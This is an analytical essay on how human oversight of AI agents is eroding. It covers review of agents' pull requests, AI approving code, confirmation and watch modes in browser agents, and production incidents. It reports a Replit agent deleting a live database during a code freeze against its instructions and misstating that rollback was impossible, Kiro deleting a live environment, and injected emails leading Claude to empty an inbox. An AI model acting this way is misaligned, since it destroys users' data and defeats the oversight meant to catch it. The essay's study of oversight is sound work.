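Many agent pull requests also merge too fast for anyone to have studied them after they were opened. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the same data were merged within six minutes. Merged agent pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some developers may have read the code in the agent's own window before opening the pull request, which would make a quick merge reasonable. But agents' pull requests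 were merged within two minutes, with no review or comment, about three times as often as people's were.

Russo's main finding is that such averages hide large differences between projects. A statistical model splits the variation in waiting times into a part between projects, τ², and a part among pull requests within the same project, σ². The share that lies between projects is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and for agents' pull requests it came to 0.39, after adjusting for the agent, the change and visible features of the project. Projects also differed more in how long they took over agents' work than over people's, with 1.76 times the variance. Some apparently wave agents through while others hold their work for hours. If competition were forcing everyone to drop review, one would expect projects to become more alike, though data from a single seven-month period can't show whether they are.

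All this data ends in July 2025, a long time ago for coding agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined a different set of full project histories and found that review had increased. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. If the competitiveness objection were right, the share should have risen, so this is the best evidence against it in the GitHub record.

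Whether agents' code gets independent review more or less often than people's depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer. In the same data, the developer who launched the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Because of this reversal, Agarwal and colleagues stopped trying to settle the question with counts and turned to building a theory from what programmers write about review.

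A smaller, later sample is less encouraging. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, of which 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. This doesn't refute the 14% figure, because the sample is small and uses a different selection of projects, but it weakens any claim that the problem has gone away.

### When people skip review more than agents do

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in five projects, where almost all the agents' pull requests came from Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Nearly all the approved pull requests from both groups were merged. Among those without approval, 12% of the agents' and 61% of the people's were merged. When a person's pull request was merged without approval, its author had usually merged it.

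These rates imply that about 19% of the agents' merged work lacked outside approval, compared with 36% of the people's. The gap was much wider in the project of Airbyte, a data company, where others approved only 17 of the 162 pull requests by people, yet 152 of the 162 were merged.

In these five projects, the agents faced a stricter check than the staff did. Staff could merge their own work, while Devin generally needed someone else to merge its code. The projects did not have to design this check for AI. It weakens when an agent works through a developer's account, because the agent then has that developer's usual permissions.

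Approval records can also show human review where an agent did the reviewing. In crewAI, one of the five projects, 220 of 283 agent pull requests have a comment from a maintainer's account stating that AI agents wrote the review. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined a fintech startup whose rules required approval from somebody other than the author. All 263 merges in the final phase of the study met the rule, but for 27% of them the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through a person's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by that person, so studies that count human approvals would include them.

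### What reviewers do with the work they read

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) looked at what happened during review. They started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests in AIDev, all from projects with at least 500 stars, and excluded 1,249 that only bots had reviewed. They then read 717 of the rest by hand.

Of the 364 merged pull requests the researchers read, 79.1% had no visible request for changes or correction by a reviewer. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added corrections directly. The remaining 5.5% were unclear. Intervention varied widely by agent, as did the share of pull requests with a human reviewer in Amplifying's later sample.

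| Agent | Merged pull requests with feedback or corrections (Peralta and colleagues) | Merged pull requests with a human reviewer (Amplifying) |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 29 of 49 | 78.3% |
| Devin | 25 of 107 | 41.7% |
| Cursor | 1 of 33 | 87.5% |
| Codex | 1 of 167 | 38.7% |
| Claude Code | 0 of 8 | 33.3% |
| Jules | Not included | 37.5% |

Copilot is near the top in both columns, which may be due to GitHub's safeguards or equally to the kind of project that uses Copilot. Cursor's jump from almost no intervention to the highest rate of human review suggests that some of these groups are too small to compare reliably.

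A reviewer can read good code and have nothing to add, so a merge without changes doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it. But Peralta and colleagues call their whole filtered set "human-reviewed", which probably overstates how much of it was reviewed. They removed only about a ninth of the pull requests, while Duma and colleagues found no review on most pull requests in a larger part of the same collection. Many of the 79.1% may have had no reviewer.

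Projects rejected agents' pull requests fairly often, 37% of the time in the filtered set, but only about a third of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues read were due to a visible failure by the agent. Others were duplicates or abandoned work, and a third had no stated reason. Code also changes before it merges more often than the 15.4% suggests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) counted every revision, whoever prompted it, and found that 45.1% of 475 merged agent pull requests had been revised, about the same share as for people's. Nearly half of the revised ones needed bug fixes, so a good deal of agents' work was still faulty when the pull request opened, and a person or program noticed before it merged.

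Reviewers may grow careless with practice, as users of permission prompts do. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and approval of people's work in the same projects fell over the period.

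Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, arguing that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before. However, they measured comments rather than inspection, and a reviewer who reads every line and finds fewer mistakes will also write fewer comments. Better code remains a possible explanation, because the agents received updates during those months and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality.

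This study and Agarwal's seem to conflict, but both could be right if more agent pull requests get a human review while each review becomes shallower.

### AI reviewers in 207 projects

The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), is about who reviews code, regardless of who wrote it. The researchers analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, mostly to find out what happens when AI reviewers join. They divided each project's history into three periods: before any AI reviewers, with language models that only comment, and with agents that can also search the code and run tools.

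Decisions on pull requests got faster in most projects. Zhong and colleagues measured the days from opening to decision per thousand lines changed. By the agent period, this fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that moved quickly to agent reviewers. It did not change significantly in projects that had embraced the earlier language models. However, dividing by size makes larger pull requests appear faster, and agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so part of the improvement may come from how speed was measured.

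Review quality did not improve by the study's measure, which counts warning signs such as very large changes or long delays. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed and in 78% to 94% of those involving AI. The gap came mainly from one sign, "review buddies", which means that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Any AI tool that a project runs on every pull request will trigger it. The other signs did not follow the same trend, so the study offers little evidence that more bugs got through.

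It also reports that when an agent started the review or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases and posted a summary, after which a person typically added one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. A count of reviews with human participation would include this one. Atlassian, which sells an AI reviewer that it calls human-in-the-loop, found that people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments when they used it (Atlassian). People may remain in the process while doing much less of the reviewing.

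### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source maintainers have their own reason to restrict agents. They are often volunteers, and a stranger with an agent can send them more code in an afternoon than they can read in a week. Agarwal and colleagues cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers stopped offering rewards for bug reports in January 2026 to stop a flood of worthless AI submissions.

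Some projects now set rules on whether contributors may use AI, whether they must disclose it and what a human has to do before submitting. But Russo found that few projects state any rule for agents, too few to test whether the rules affect how long agents' work waits. Such rules show that a project can refuse to weaken its review to take in more contributions. They are weaker evidence about companies, because a volunteer project that turns agents away gives up some contributions but has no customers to lose.

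### What companies report about their own review

The broadest recent evidence from outside open source is a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026) reported the results in November in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies worry about how agent-written code is reviewed.

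Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Yet 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. These answers are compatible because many teams use both agent and human review. They suggest that few teams had dropped human review altogether by late 2026, even though the pressure on it was widespread.

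The reviews may not be very thorough. Of the respondents, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as they understood human-written ones. The 82% is probably an overestimate, because people were answering about themselves and their own employers, and few like to admit that nobody reads the code.

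### Companies that let AI approve

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has gone further. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and AI approves 19.2% with no human reviewer. Separate agents check, among other things, whether the pull request's description makes sense, the code matches it, and the logic is right. The system does not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review.

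Intercom reports good outcomes, but its most striking figures compare code by who wrote it, not who approved it. It reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the part that runs on its servers) and 5.39% of human-written ones. If agents write nearly everything, people probably write the most awkward changes, which would break more often whoever reviewed them. Intercom also reports no reverts in a pilot of AI approval, but the pilot covered just over 100 pull requests, so the true rate could still be about 3%. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% over nine months while the company doubled its deployments, though much else changed in that time too.

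Vercel, a company that hosts websites, ran a better test, described in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A model labels each pull request as high or low risk. High-risk changes, such as those to payments or logins, still need human review, and an agent approves the rest. Before starting, Vercel set limits on reverts and rollbacks, and exceeding them would end the experiment.

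Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. This difference could be due to chance, since both reverts would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time if review made no difference. Vercel also didn't assign changes at random, and engineers presumably asked for review when they were less sure of their work. Still, the results are good evidence that human review adds little to the short-term safety of changes to styling or documentation. Like the revert rate for Claude Code, though, they may not reflect damage that takes longer to appear.

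Both companies made the change to work faster. Intercom's technology chief had set a goal of doubling the research and development division's productivity within a year, and review was slowing the work. At Vercel, pull requests had waited an average of 29 hours to merge, and the change cut that to 10.9 hours. Neither company cites losing a customer to a faster rival.

The practice is spreading as companies follow one another's example. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* credits Intercom and one other company with publishing "the playbook" that Rewind followed. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a similar system at Customer.io, a marketing software company. At Ona, which sells coding agents, a bot approved its first pull request on 13 March 2026. Stark reports that Ona's head of product design and engineering must explicitly approve any change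 to the bot's approval criteria, including a switch to another AI model. People at Ona therefore still control the criteria, even if they no longer see each change the bot approves.

### Peer review and self-review

When a colleague no longer reads the code, often only the developer who directed the agent does. Michaela Greiler calls this self-review in *From Peer Review to Self-Review*, and thinks it has advantages. The developer already knows what the change is for, can question the agent at once and doesn't have to wait for anyone. Self-review also avoids conflict between colleagues. In one survey that Greiler cites, 77% of 154 developers had experienced interpersonal conflict over code review at least sometimes.

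Review by agents is less independent than review by a colleague. If a developer misunderstands a requirement and passes the mistake on to an agent, the agent may write code and tests that both reflect it, then explain convincingly why everything works. A second agent given the same description may well agree, so the feature can pass every check and still be wrong. A colleague who has talked to the customer might catch the mistake.

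Greiler adds that people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and that AI models tend to agree with their users. Asking an agent "is this correct?" is therefore a weak test, and asking which assumptions the code makes and how each could fail is a better one. Even with better questions, colleagues lose the shared understanding they gained by reading each other's changes. Greiler would keep peer review but change its purpose. The developer who directed the agent would check the details, and colleagues would challenge the assumptions, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher.

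Defenders of automatic approval reply that human review was already shallow. At Vercel, people had approved over half of the pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes, so the company calls mandatory review "theater". Shallow review is older than coding agents. Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without comment. Intercom points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused its past outages.

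Like Anthropic in its estimate from past incidents, Intercom counts the failures of human review but not the outages that reviewers prevented. Approvals without comments are better evidence, though many small changes need no comment.

The reply also doesn't answer most of Greiler's argument. The colleague reviewing the code didn't write the instructions, and replacing that person with an agent working from the same instructions removes the one reader likely to question them. This is true even though a colleague who skims is poor at finding bugs and a machine may well be better at it.

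Vercel's own results suggest that reviews had been shallow partly because of workload. After the change, each reviewer had about five pull requests a week instead of 13, and the share of high-risk pull requests in which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The new risk labels may have prompted some of those concerns. Reviewers rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, the same share as before. One change that the classifier had marked high risk, to the code that redirects visitors, caused an incident after a person approved it.

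## Confirmation steps in agents that use browsers and computers

Reviewers can catch a coding agent's mistake in a pull request before they merge the code, but when an agent shops or sends email, the order or message goes out as soon as the agent clicks the button.

These computer-use agents work through the same screens that people do. The agent takes a screenshot, interprets it, moves a cursor or types, and then takes another screenshot to see the result. This lets it use almost any website or program, but it also misreads things. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that got characters wrong in long strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, because it almost always read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting them.

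OpenAI also ran that agent, Operator, without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from customers, such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. In the other five, Operator emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and, in two cases, removed the labels from a batch of emails.

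### Confirming, watching and refusing

Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Techyes' *Anthropic claude code cowork ai control computer* traces this capability into Anthropic's later products. Anthropic offered it to developers as a building block, so each developer decided when the finished agent should ask the user for confirmation.

OpenAI's Operator, released to ordinary users in January 2025, had fixed rules. It asked the user for confirmation before finishing an action with outside effects, such as a purchase. On email and other sensitive sites, "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator refused some tasks outright, such as trading shares.

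According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator, kept this structure and required users to watch it on banking sites too. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's announcement of its web browser, describes a similar pause on financial sites. Willison thought Atlas's main defence was expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times.

Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, in August 2025. In one test without safeguards, a fake email told Claude to delete the user's messages "for security reasons", and Claude emptied the inbox without asking (eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*). For the pilot, Anthropic required confirmation before Claude published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data (BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*).

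| Product | Asks before | Requires watching on | Refuses or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Purchases, emails, deleting calendar events | Email and some other sensitive sites | Banking transactions, share trading, high-stakes decisions |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Purchases, emails, changes to who can see a document | Email and bank accounts | Account transfers, gambling, buying regulated goods |
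| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | Purchases, publishing, sharing personal data | No site | Financial, adult and pirated-content sites |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | "Many important actions" | Financial and some other sensitive sites | Running code, downloading files, installing extensions |

### How often the agents asked

A confirmation rule helps only if the agent recognises when it applies. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a version of Operator built on a newer model, o3. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it published scores for that agent and both versions of Operator.

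| Agent | Score at release | Score in the ChatGPT agent system card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator (o3) | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The two Operator scores fell by one or two points between publications. Chance would produce differences of that size in a sample of about 600 tasks, so the small gaps between agents are weak evidence of a real difference. OpenAI also says ChatGPT agent's score of 91.0% is too low, because many of its apparent failures were faults in the test.

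The agents did better where mistakes would do more harm. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It was less reliable at refusing tasks, turning down 89% of high-stakes financial ones, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. That seems optimistic. If the agent asks before a share r of its mistakes and the user catches a share a of those, confirmations prevent

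r × a

of them. With r at 92%, a 90% reduction requires users to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are shown. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the reduction would be about 13%. Shoppers probably do better than the testers did, since most people can recognise the wrong pair of shoes and it is their own money. But OpenAI doesn't report testing whether users noticed the errors. It also doesn't report how often Operator asked unnecessarily, which would affect how long people went on reading the questions.

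These scores are from 2025. OpenAI's help pages don't report how often its current browser agent asks for confirmation when it should. Anthropic's don't report this for Claude in Chrome either, though they do give attack rates.

### How OpenAI dropped watch mode

Watch mode was the most demanding of these safeguards, because a user who has to watch the whole task saves little time by delegating it. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that it might revisit the requirement.

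OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose browser runs on a remote computer. At launch, the browser worked only on public pages and stopped if a site required a login or payment, according to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI added logins in August 2026 through a form that hides the password from the model (MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*).

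ChatGPT's agent now keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, so nobody has to watch it. According to OpenAI's current help page, it still asks before making a payment, a booking or taking another action that would be hard to reverse. By default, it also asks before visiting a new website. Users can instead have ChatGPT review the address for them or allow every site, though OpenAI advises against allowing every site. Under either setting, the agent still asks before taking a consequential action.

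OpenAI makes a similar distinction in Codex, which can operate desktop apps as well as write code. When Auto-review is on, an automated reviewer decides whether Codex may visit a new website, but the user still decides whether it may operate an app. The same reviewer handles risky shell commands, so OpenAI seems to consider control of a user's desktop a different kind of permission.

### How Anthropic moved approvals to a machine

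Anthropic loosened its rules in stages. In November 2025, it let Claude in Chrome carry out a whole task once the user had approved a plan, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. In August 2026, it turned the extension's side panel into a session of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The new panel starts in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude's actions instead of the user.

Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* lists submitting a form, sending a message and downloading a file among the actions this check reviews. In the pilot, a person had to confirm anything Claude published, but now an automated system can approve it.

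According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older panel shows users a plan to approve. When users switch the new panel to Manual, Claude may instead ask a question or two and then requests approval for each action. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests. If people treat browser tasks the same way, Anthropic removed from the new panel the form of approval that they examine most closely.

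In October 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in most of its other apps. This made little difference to the Chrome panel, which already started in auto mode, but it mattered more for the browser built into the desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* presents that browser as a way for users to hand over web tasks while they do something else.

The choice of mode also affects connectors, the direct links between Claude and services such as Gmail. If a connector tool is set to "Needs approval", Manual mode asks the user each time, while Auto mode runs the tool without asking unless the automated check flags a risk. Tools set to "Always allow" mostly skip that check as well.

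Users can still keep some approvals. Anthropic is gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting that requires a prompt for a chosen tool in every mode (*Get started with Claude Cowork*). A user could set it for the tool that sends email. Users who last chose Manual mode also keep it, and Enterprise customers still start in Manual outside the Chrome panel (*Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*).

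Anthropic's descriptions of the remaining prompts conflict. In August, Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* listed a prompt before Claude acts on each new site as one of the safety layers. The newer Team and Enterprise guidance omits this prompt, but Anthropic still promises it in the help page for the built-in browser. The permissions guide prohibits purchases, while the August announcement says Claude asks before making one, so neither version lets Claude spend money on its own.

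| Action | ChatGPT's cloud browser, late 2026 | Claude's browser agents in auto mode, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new site | Asks, but users can switch this off | Asks before financial sites. Anthropic's guidance on other sites conflicts |
| Sending a message | Asks if the action would be hard to reverse | The classifier decides |
| Making a payment | Asks | Refuses or asks, depending on which guidance is right |
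| Permanently deleting files | Asks if the action would be hard to reverse | Refuses in Chrome, and asks elsewhere in Cowork |
| Entering sensitive information | Has the user type passwords into a separate form | Asks |

Claude's users can also choose Skip mode, which has no automatic check on Claude's actions. Claude is still supposed to ask before it permanently deletes a file, grants an authorisation or enters sensitive information, so Skip mode keeps more confirmations than bypass mode does in Claude Code.

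### Control of the whole desktop

Claude has been able to operate other programs on a subscriber's computer since March 2026. The feature is off by default and still in beta. Claude asks permission before it uses each app, and Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps unless the user allows them, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

Approving an app gives Claude broad permission. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude then clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools", and that no sandbox separates it from what is on the screen. A user who approves an email program gives Claude access to everything in it, and a link that Claude clicks there can open in a browser it has no permission to use.

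The user can stop the agent with the Esc key. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide by the security vendor Harmonic Security, notes that the system intercepts the key press so an attacker can't use it to dismiss a warning. But somebody has to be there to stop the agent. Anthropic lets people direct their computer from a phone, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6* that people who do this are "very much not keeping a close eye on that desktop".

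### Why some confirmations lasted

Routine approvals disappeared from browser agents almost as quickly as from coding agents. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in its other apps about ten weeks after it did so in Claude Code. Browser agents differ from coding agents mainly in their confirmations before consequential actions. OpenAI introduced a confirmation step for purchases in January 2025 and still had one nearly two years later, in a different product built on much stronger models.

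Whether an action can be undone explains much of why some actions need a person's approval and others don't. Payments and permanent deletions still require approval or are forbidden, while ordinary clicks don't need it. Messages are an exception, because they are hard to take back but Anthropic lets its classifier approve them. Claude Code also normally lets its classifier approve commands that wipe a database, which can be just as permanent.

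Prompt injection is a serious risk for any agent that reads web pages. Planted instructions succeeded against Claude in 23.6% of the pilot's tests without safeguards, and against the o3 version of Operator in 20% of OpenAI's tests of the model alone. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now puts the rate below 0.08% with safeguards. The tests differ too much for us to calculate how much the defences improved, but Anthropic loosened its rules as they got better. For example, it used to block Claude from financial sites, and now Claude asks the user first.

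Injection is a poorer explanation of which rules survived. A confirmation before payment does not stop an attack that makes the agent copy private messages into a web form. Watching the agent or limiting which sites it can visit would help more, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relaxed those protections. OpenAI may have more reason than Anthropic to keep its confirmations, because its models were more vulnerable on browser tasks in the July test that Anthropic commissioned.

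There is little evidence that liability explains the confirmation rules. Anthropic tells customers that they remain responsible for everything Claude does for them, including sending messages and making purchases. If that clause determined the rules, Anthropic would have little reason to treat messages and purchases differently. A company might still want a click as proof that the customer agreed to pay, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this reason in its help pages.

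Lower reliability must have mattered at first. Futurism quoted an early Operator user who found it "simply too slow" and complained that it failed to ask for help when it clearly needed to. Anthropic still describes working through the screen as slower and more error-prone than using a connector, which fits with keeping desktop control off by default. But the models have improved greatly since January 2025, and OpenAI's confirmation before payment hasn't changed. If reliability were the main reason for that step, OpenAI would likely have started to relax it by now.

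People have also used these agents less, so they have had fewer chances to get tired of the prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives a limit of 40 requests a month on the Plus plan. If each request needed two confirmations, someone who used the full allowance would answer 80 prompts a month. A programmer can easily see more than that in one session with a coding agent. This explanation fits the record, but neither company has published approval rates for browser agents that would show whether users read what they confirm.

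Another, simpler reason is that asking once at the end takes very little time. If an agent spends ten minutes filling a shopping basket and the user takes ten seconds to confirm the order, checking takes 1.6% of the total time. A rival that dropped the confirmation would save almost no time, and its agent would sometimes buy the wrong item.

That calculation depends on the user being there to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic now both encourage people to leave these agents working unattended, so the confirmation before payment may soon delay tasks much more than it has so far.

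## Production failures after which companies restored human approval

A company that drops human approval can restore it after an expensive accident. If companies did this reliably, competition could not remove approval permanently, because they would restore part of it after every serious loss. A company can learn from an accident that the cost of an agent's mistakes (c in the earlier speed-up formula) is larger than the time it saved by dropping approval.

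But a company can also respond with a technical limit, such as cutting off the agent's access to live data. Although that may well make customers safer, the agent still acts without anyone's approval, so the limit isn't evidence against the competitiveness objection. Three incidents got enough press coverage to compare what went wrong with what the company changed.

| Incident | What the AI could do | What it cost | What the company added | Type of control |
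|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change an app's code and its live database | A customer's live data, until he recovered it | Separate databases for testing and live use | Technical limit |
| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | Change a live system with an engineer's permissions | A reported 13 hours of a cost-tracking service in one region | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems | Human approval |
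| Amazon's online shop, March 2026 | Advise an engineer, by Amazon's account | Several outages, one of nearly six hours | Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to the press. Amazon denies it | Disputed |

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts apps, including for people who can't program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was 
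testing the agent for 12 days when it deleted his production database, which held the app's live data.

Lemkin had called a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. The agent was also under a rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and it acknowledged in its logs that it had broken that rule, according to Analytics India Magazine. Human approval was therefore required, but only by an instruction to the agent. Claude Code in Manual mode holds a command back until the user answers, and no software did that here. The case is good evidence that asking an agent to wait for approval is not enough, but it provides little evidence about approval that software enforces.

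The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. He recovered the data by hand anyway (Fortune, 2025), so the lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". In the post, which NDTV reproduced, he said staff had started automatically separating development databases from production ones. With that separation, an agent that runs the same command while building an app destroys only test data. He also pointed to backups that users can restore with one click, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

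None of these changes makes an agent wait for human approval. Masad said a planning mode was in development that would let users discuss the work without the agent touching their code. This comes closest, but users who want speed can skip it.

Separate databases probably have a good chance of lasting, because they add no waiting time and a rival would gain nothing by removing them. For the same reason, their survival would not show whether human approval can survive competition.

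### Kiro and the AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

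Amazon replied that the event was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It said no customer had asked about the interruption. AWS had a far worse outage that October, which took many customers' apps offline, including ChatGPT.

The Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes employees who said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them. Changes of this kind normally needed approval from a second person, who could have stopped the deletion, but this engineer didn't need that approval. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts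 off.

Amazon blamed user error, a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The misconfigured role explains why nothing blocked the deletion, but not why Kiro tried to delete a working environment, which an experienced engineer would be less likely to do. Both the loose permissions and Kiro's action seem to have been necessary for the outage.

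The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. This is the clearest case of a company adding human approval after an agent caused damage, and Amazon did it after a loss it considered very minor. But the wording suggests that a colleague approves access to the live system, which is a weaker check than approving each command because an agent could still do a great deal of damage once it has access. And if a second person's approval was already normal, Amazon was partly closing a gap in an existing rule.

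### The disputed sign-off rule

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting about them.

The Financial Times obtained Treadwell's briefing note and reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. If Amazon had adopted this rule and kept it, that would be strong evidence against the objection, because a large company in a competitive market would be paying its most expensive engineers to check AI-assisted work.

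Amazon says it introduced no such rule. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, a human was already in the loop, because the AI only gave advice and a person acted on it. Gwern Branwen calls such systems tool AIs, as opposed to agents. Requiring approval would not have helped unless the approver knew that the wiki was out of date. A senior engineer might have known, which is a better argument for the reported rule than general distrust of AI. Amazon blamed its systems for letting one team's error spread too widely, which suggests a technical fix.

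The internal documents suggest that Amazon was more worried about AI than it admitted in its public statement. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that an early version of the meeting document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

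Business Insider reported a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" that covered about 335 of the systems that most directly affect customers. In the document, which NDTV quotes, Treadwell promised "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

These accounts may be compatible. Amazon could have drafted the sign-off rule and never adopted it. Or it could have slowed down all changes to its critical systems, whether or not AI wrote the code, and then truthfully denied imposing new approvals on engineers who use AI. The second explanation fits the reset's wording slightly better, since the wording refers to changes in general. Either way, the sign-off rule is not a confirmed case of restored human approval.

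### Whether Amazon's controls lasted

Treadwell announced the reset as temporary. If its 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended on 8 June. If the reset expired on schedule, that is weak evidence that competition ended it, much weaker than if it was cut short because teams were falling behind.

Amazon was pushing the same engineers to go faster during those 90 days. *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises another internal document that Business Insider obtained. About 60% of the retail engineering teams had adopted "AI-native" practices by February. Amazon wanted 80% to do so, and expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold that year. Under a sign-off rule, a team that did this would need ten times as much review time from its senior engineers, unless they checked each change more quickly.

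Amazon's retail division did commit in writing to some oversight. One of its engineering principles, published in Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026), requires every AI system the division deploys to be understandable and traceable, even if that makes the system perform worse and cost more. But engineers can trace an agent's actions afterwards, so the principle doesn't require anyone to approve them beforehand.

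By June, Eric Brandwine, one of Amazon's senior security engineers, was sceptical of human approval. He told The Register that people asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Anthropic and OpenAI make much the same argument for their machine reviewers, but Brandwine was describing how Amazon controls agents in its own business.

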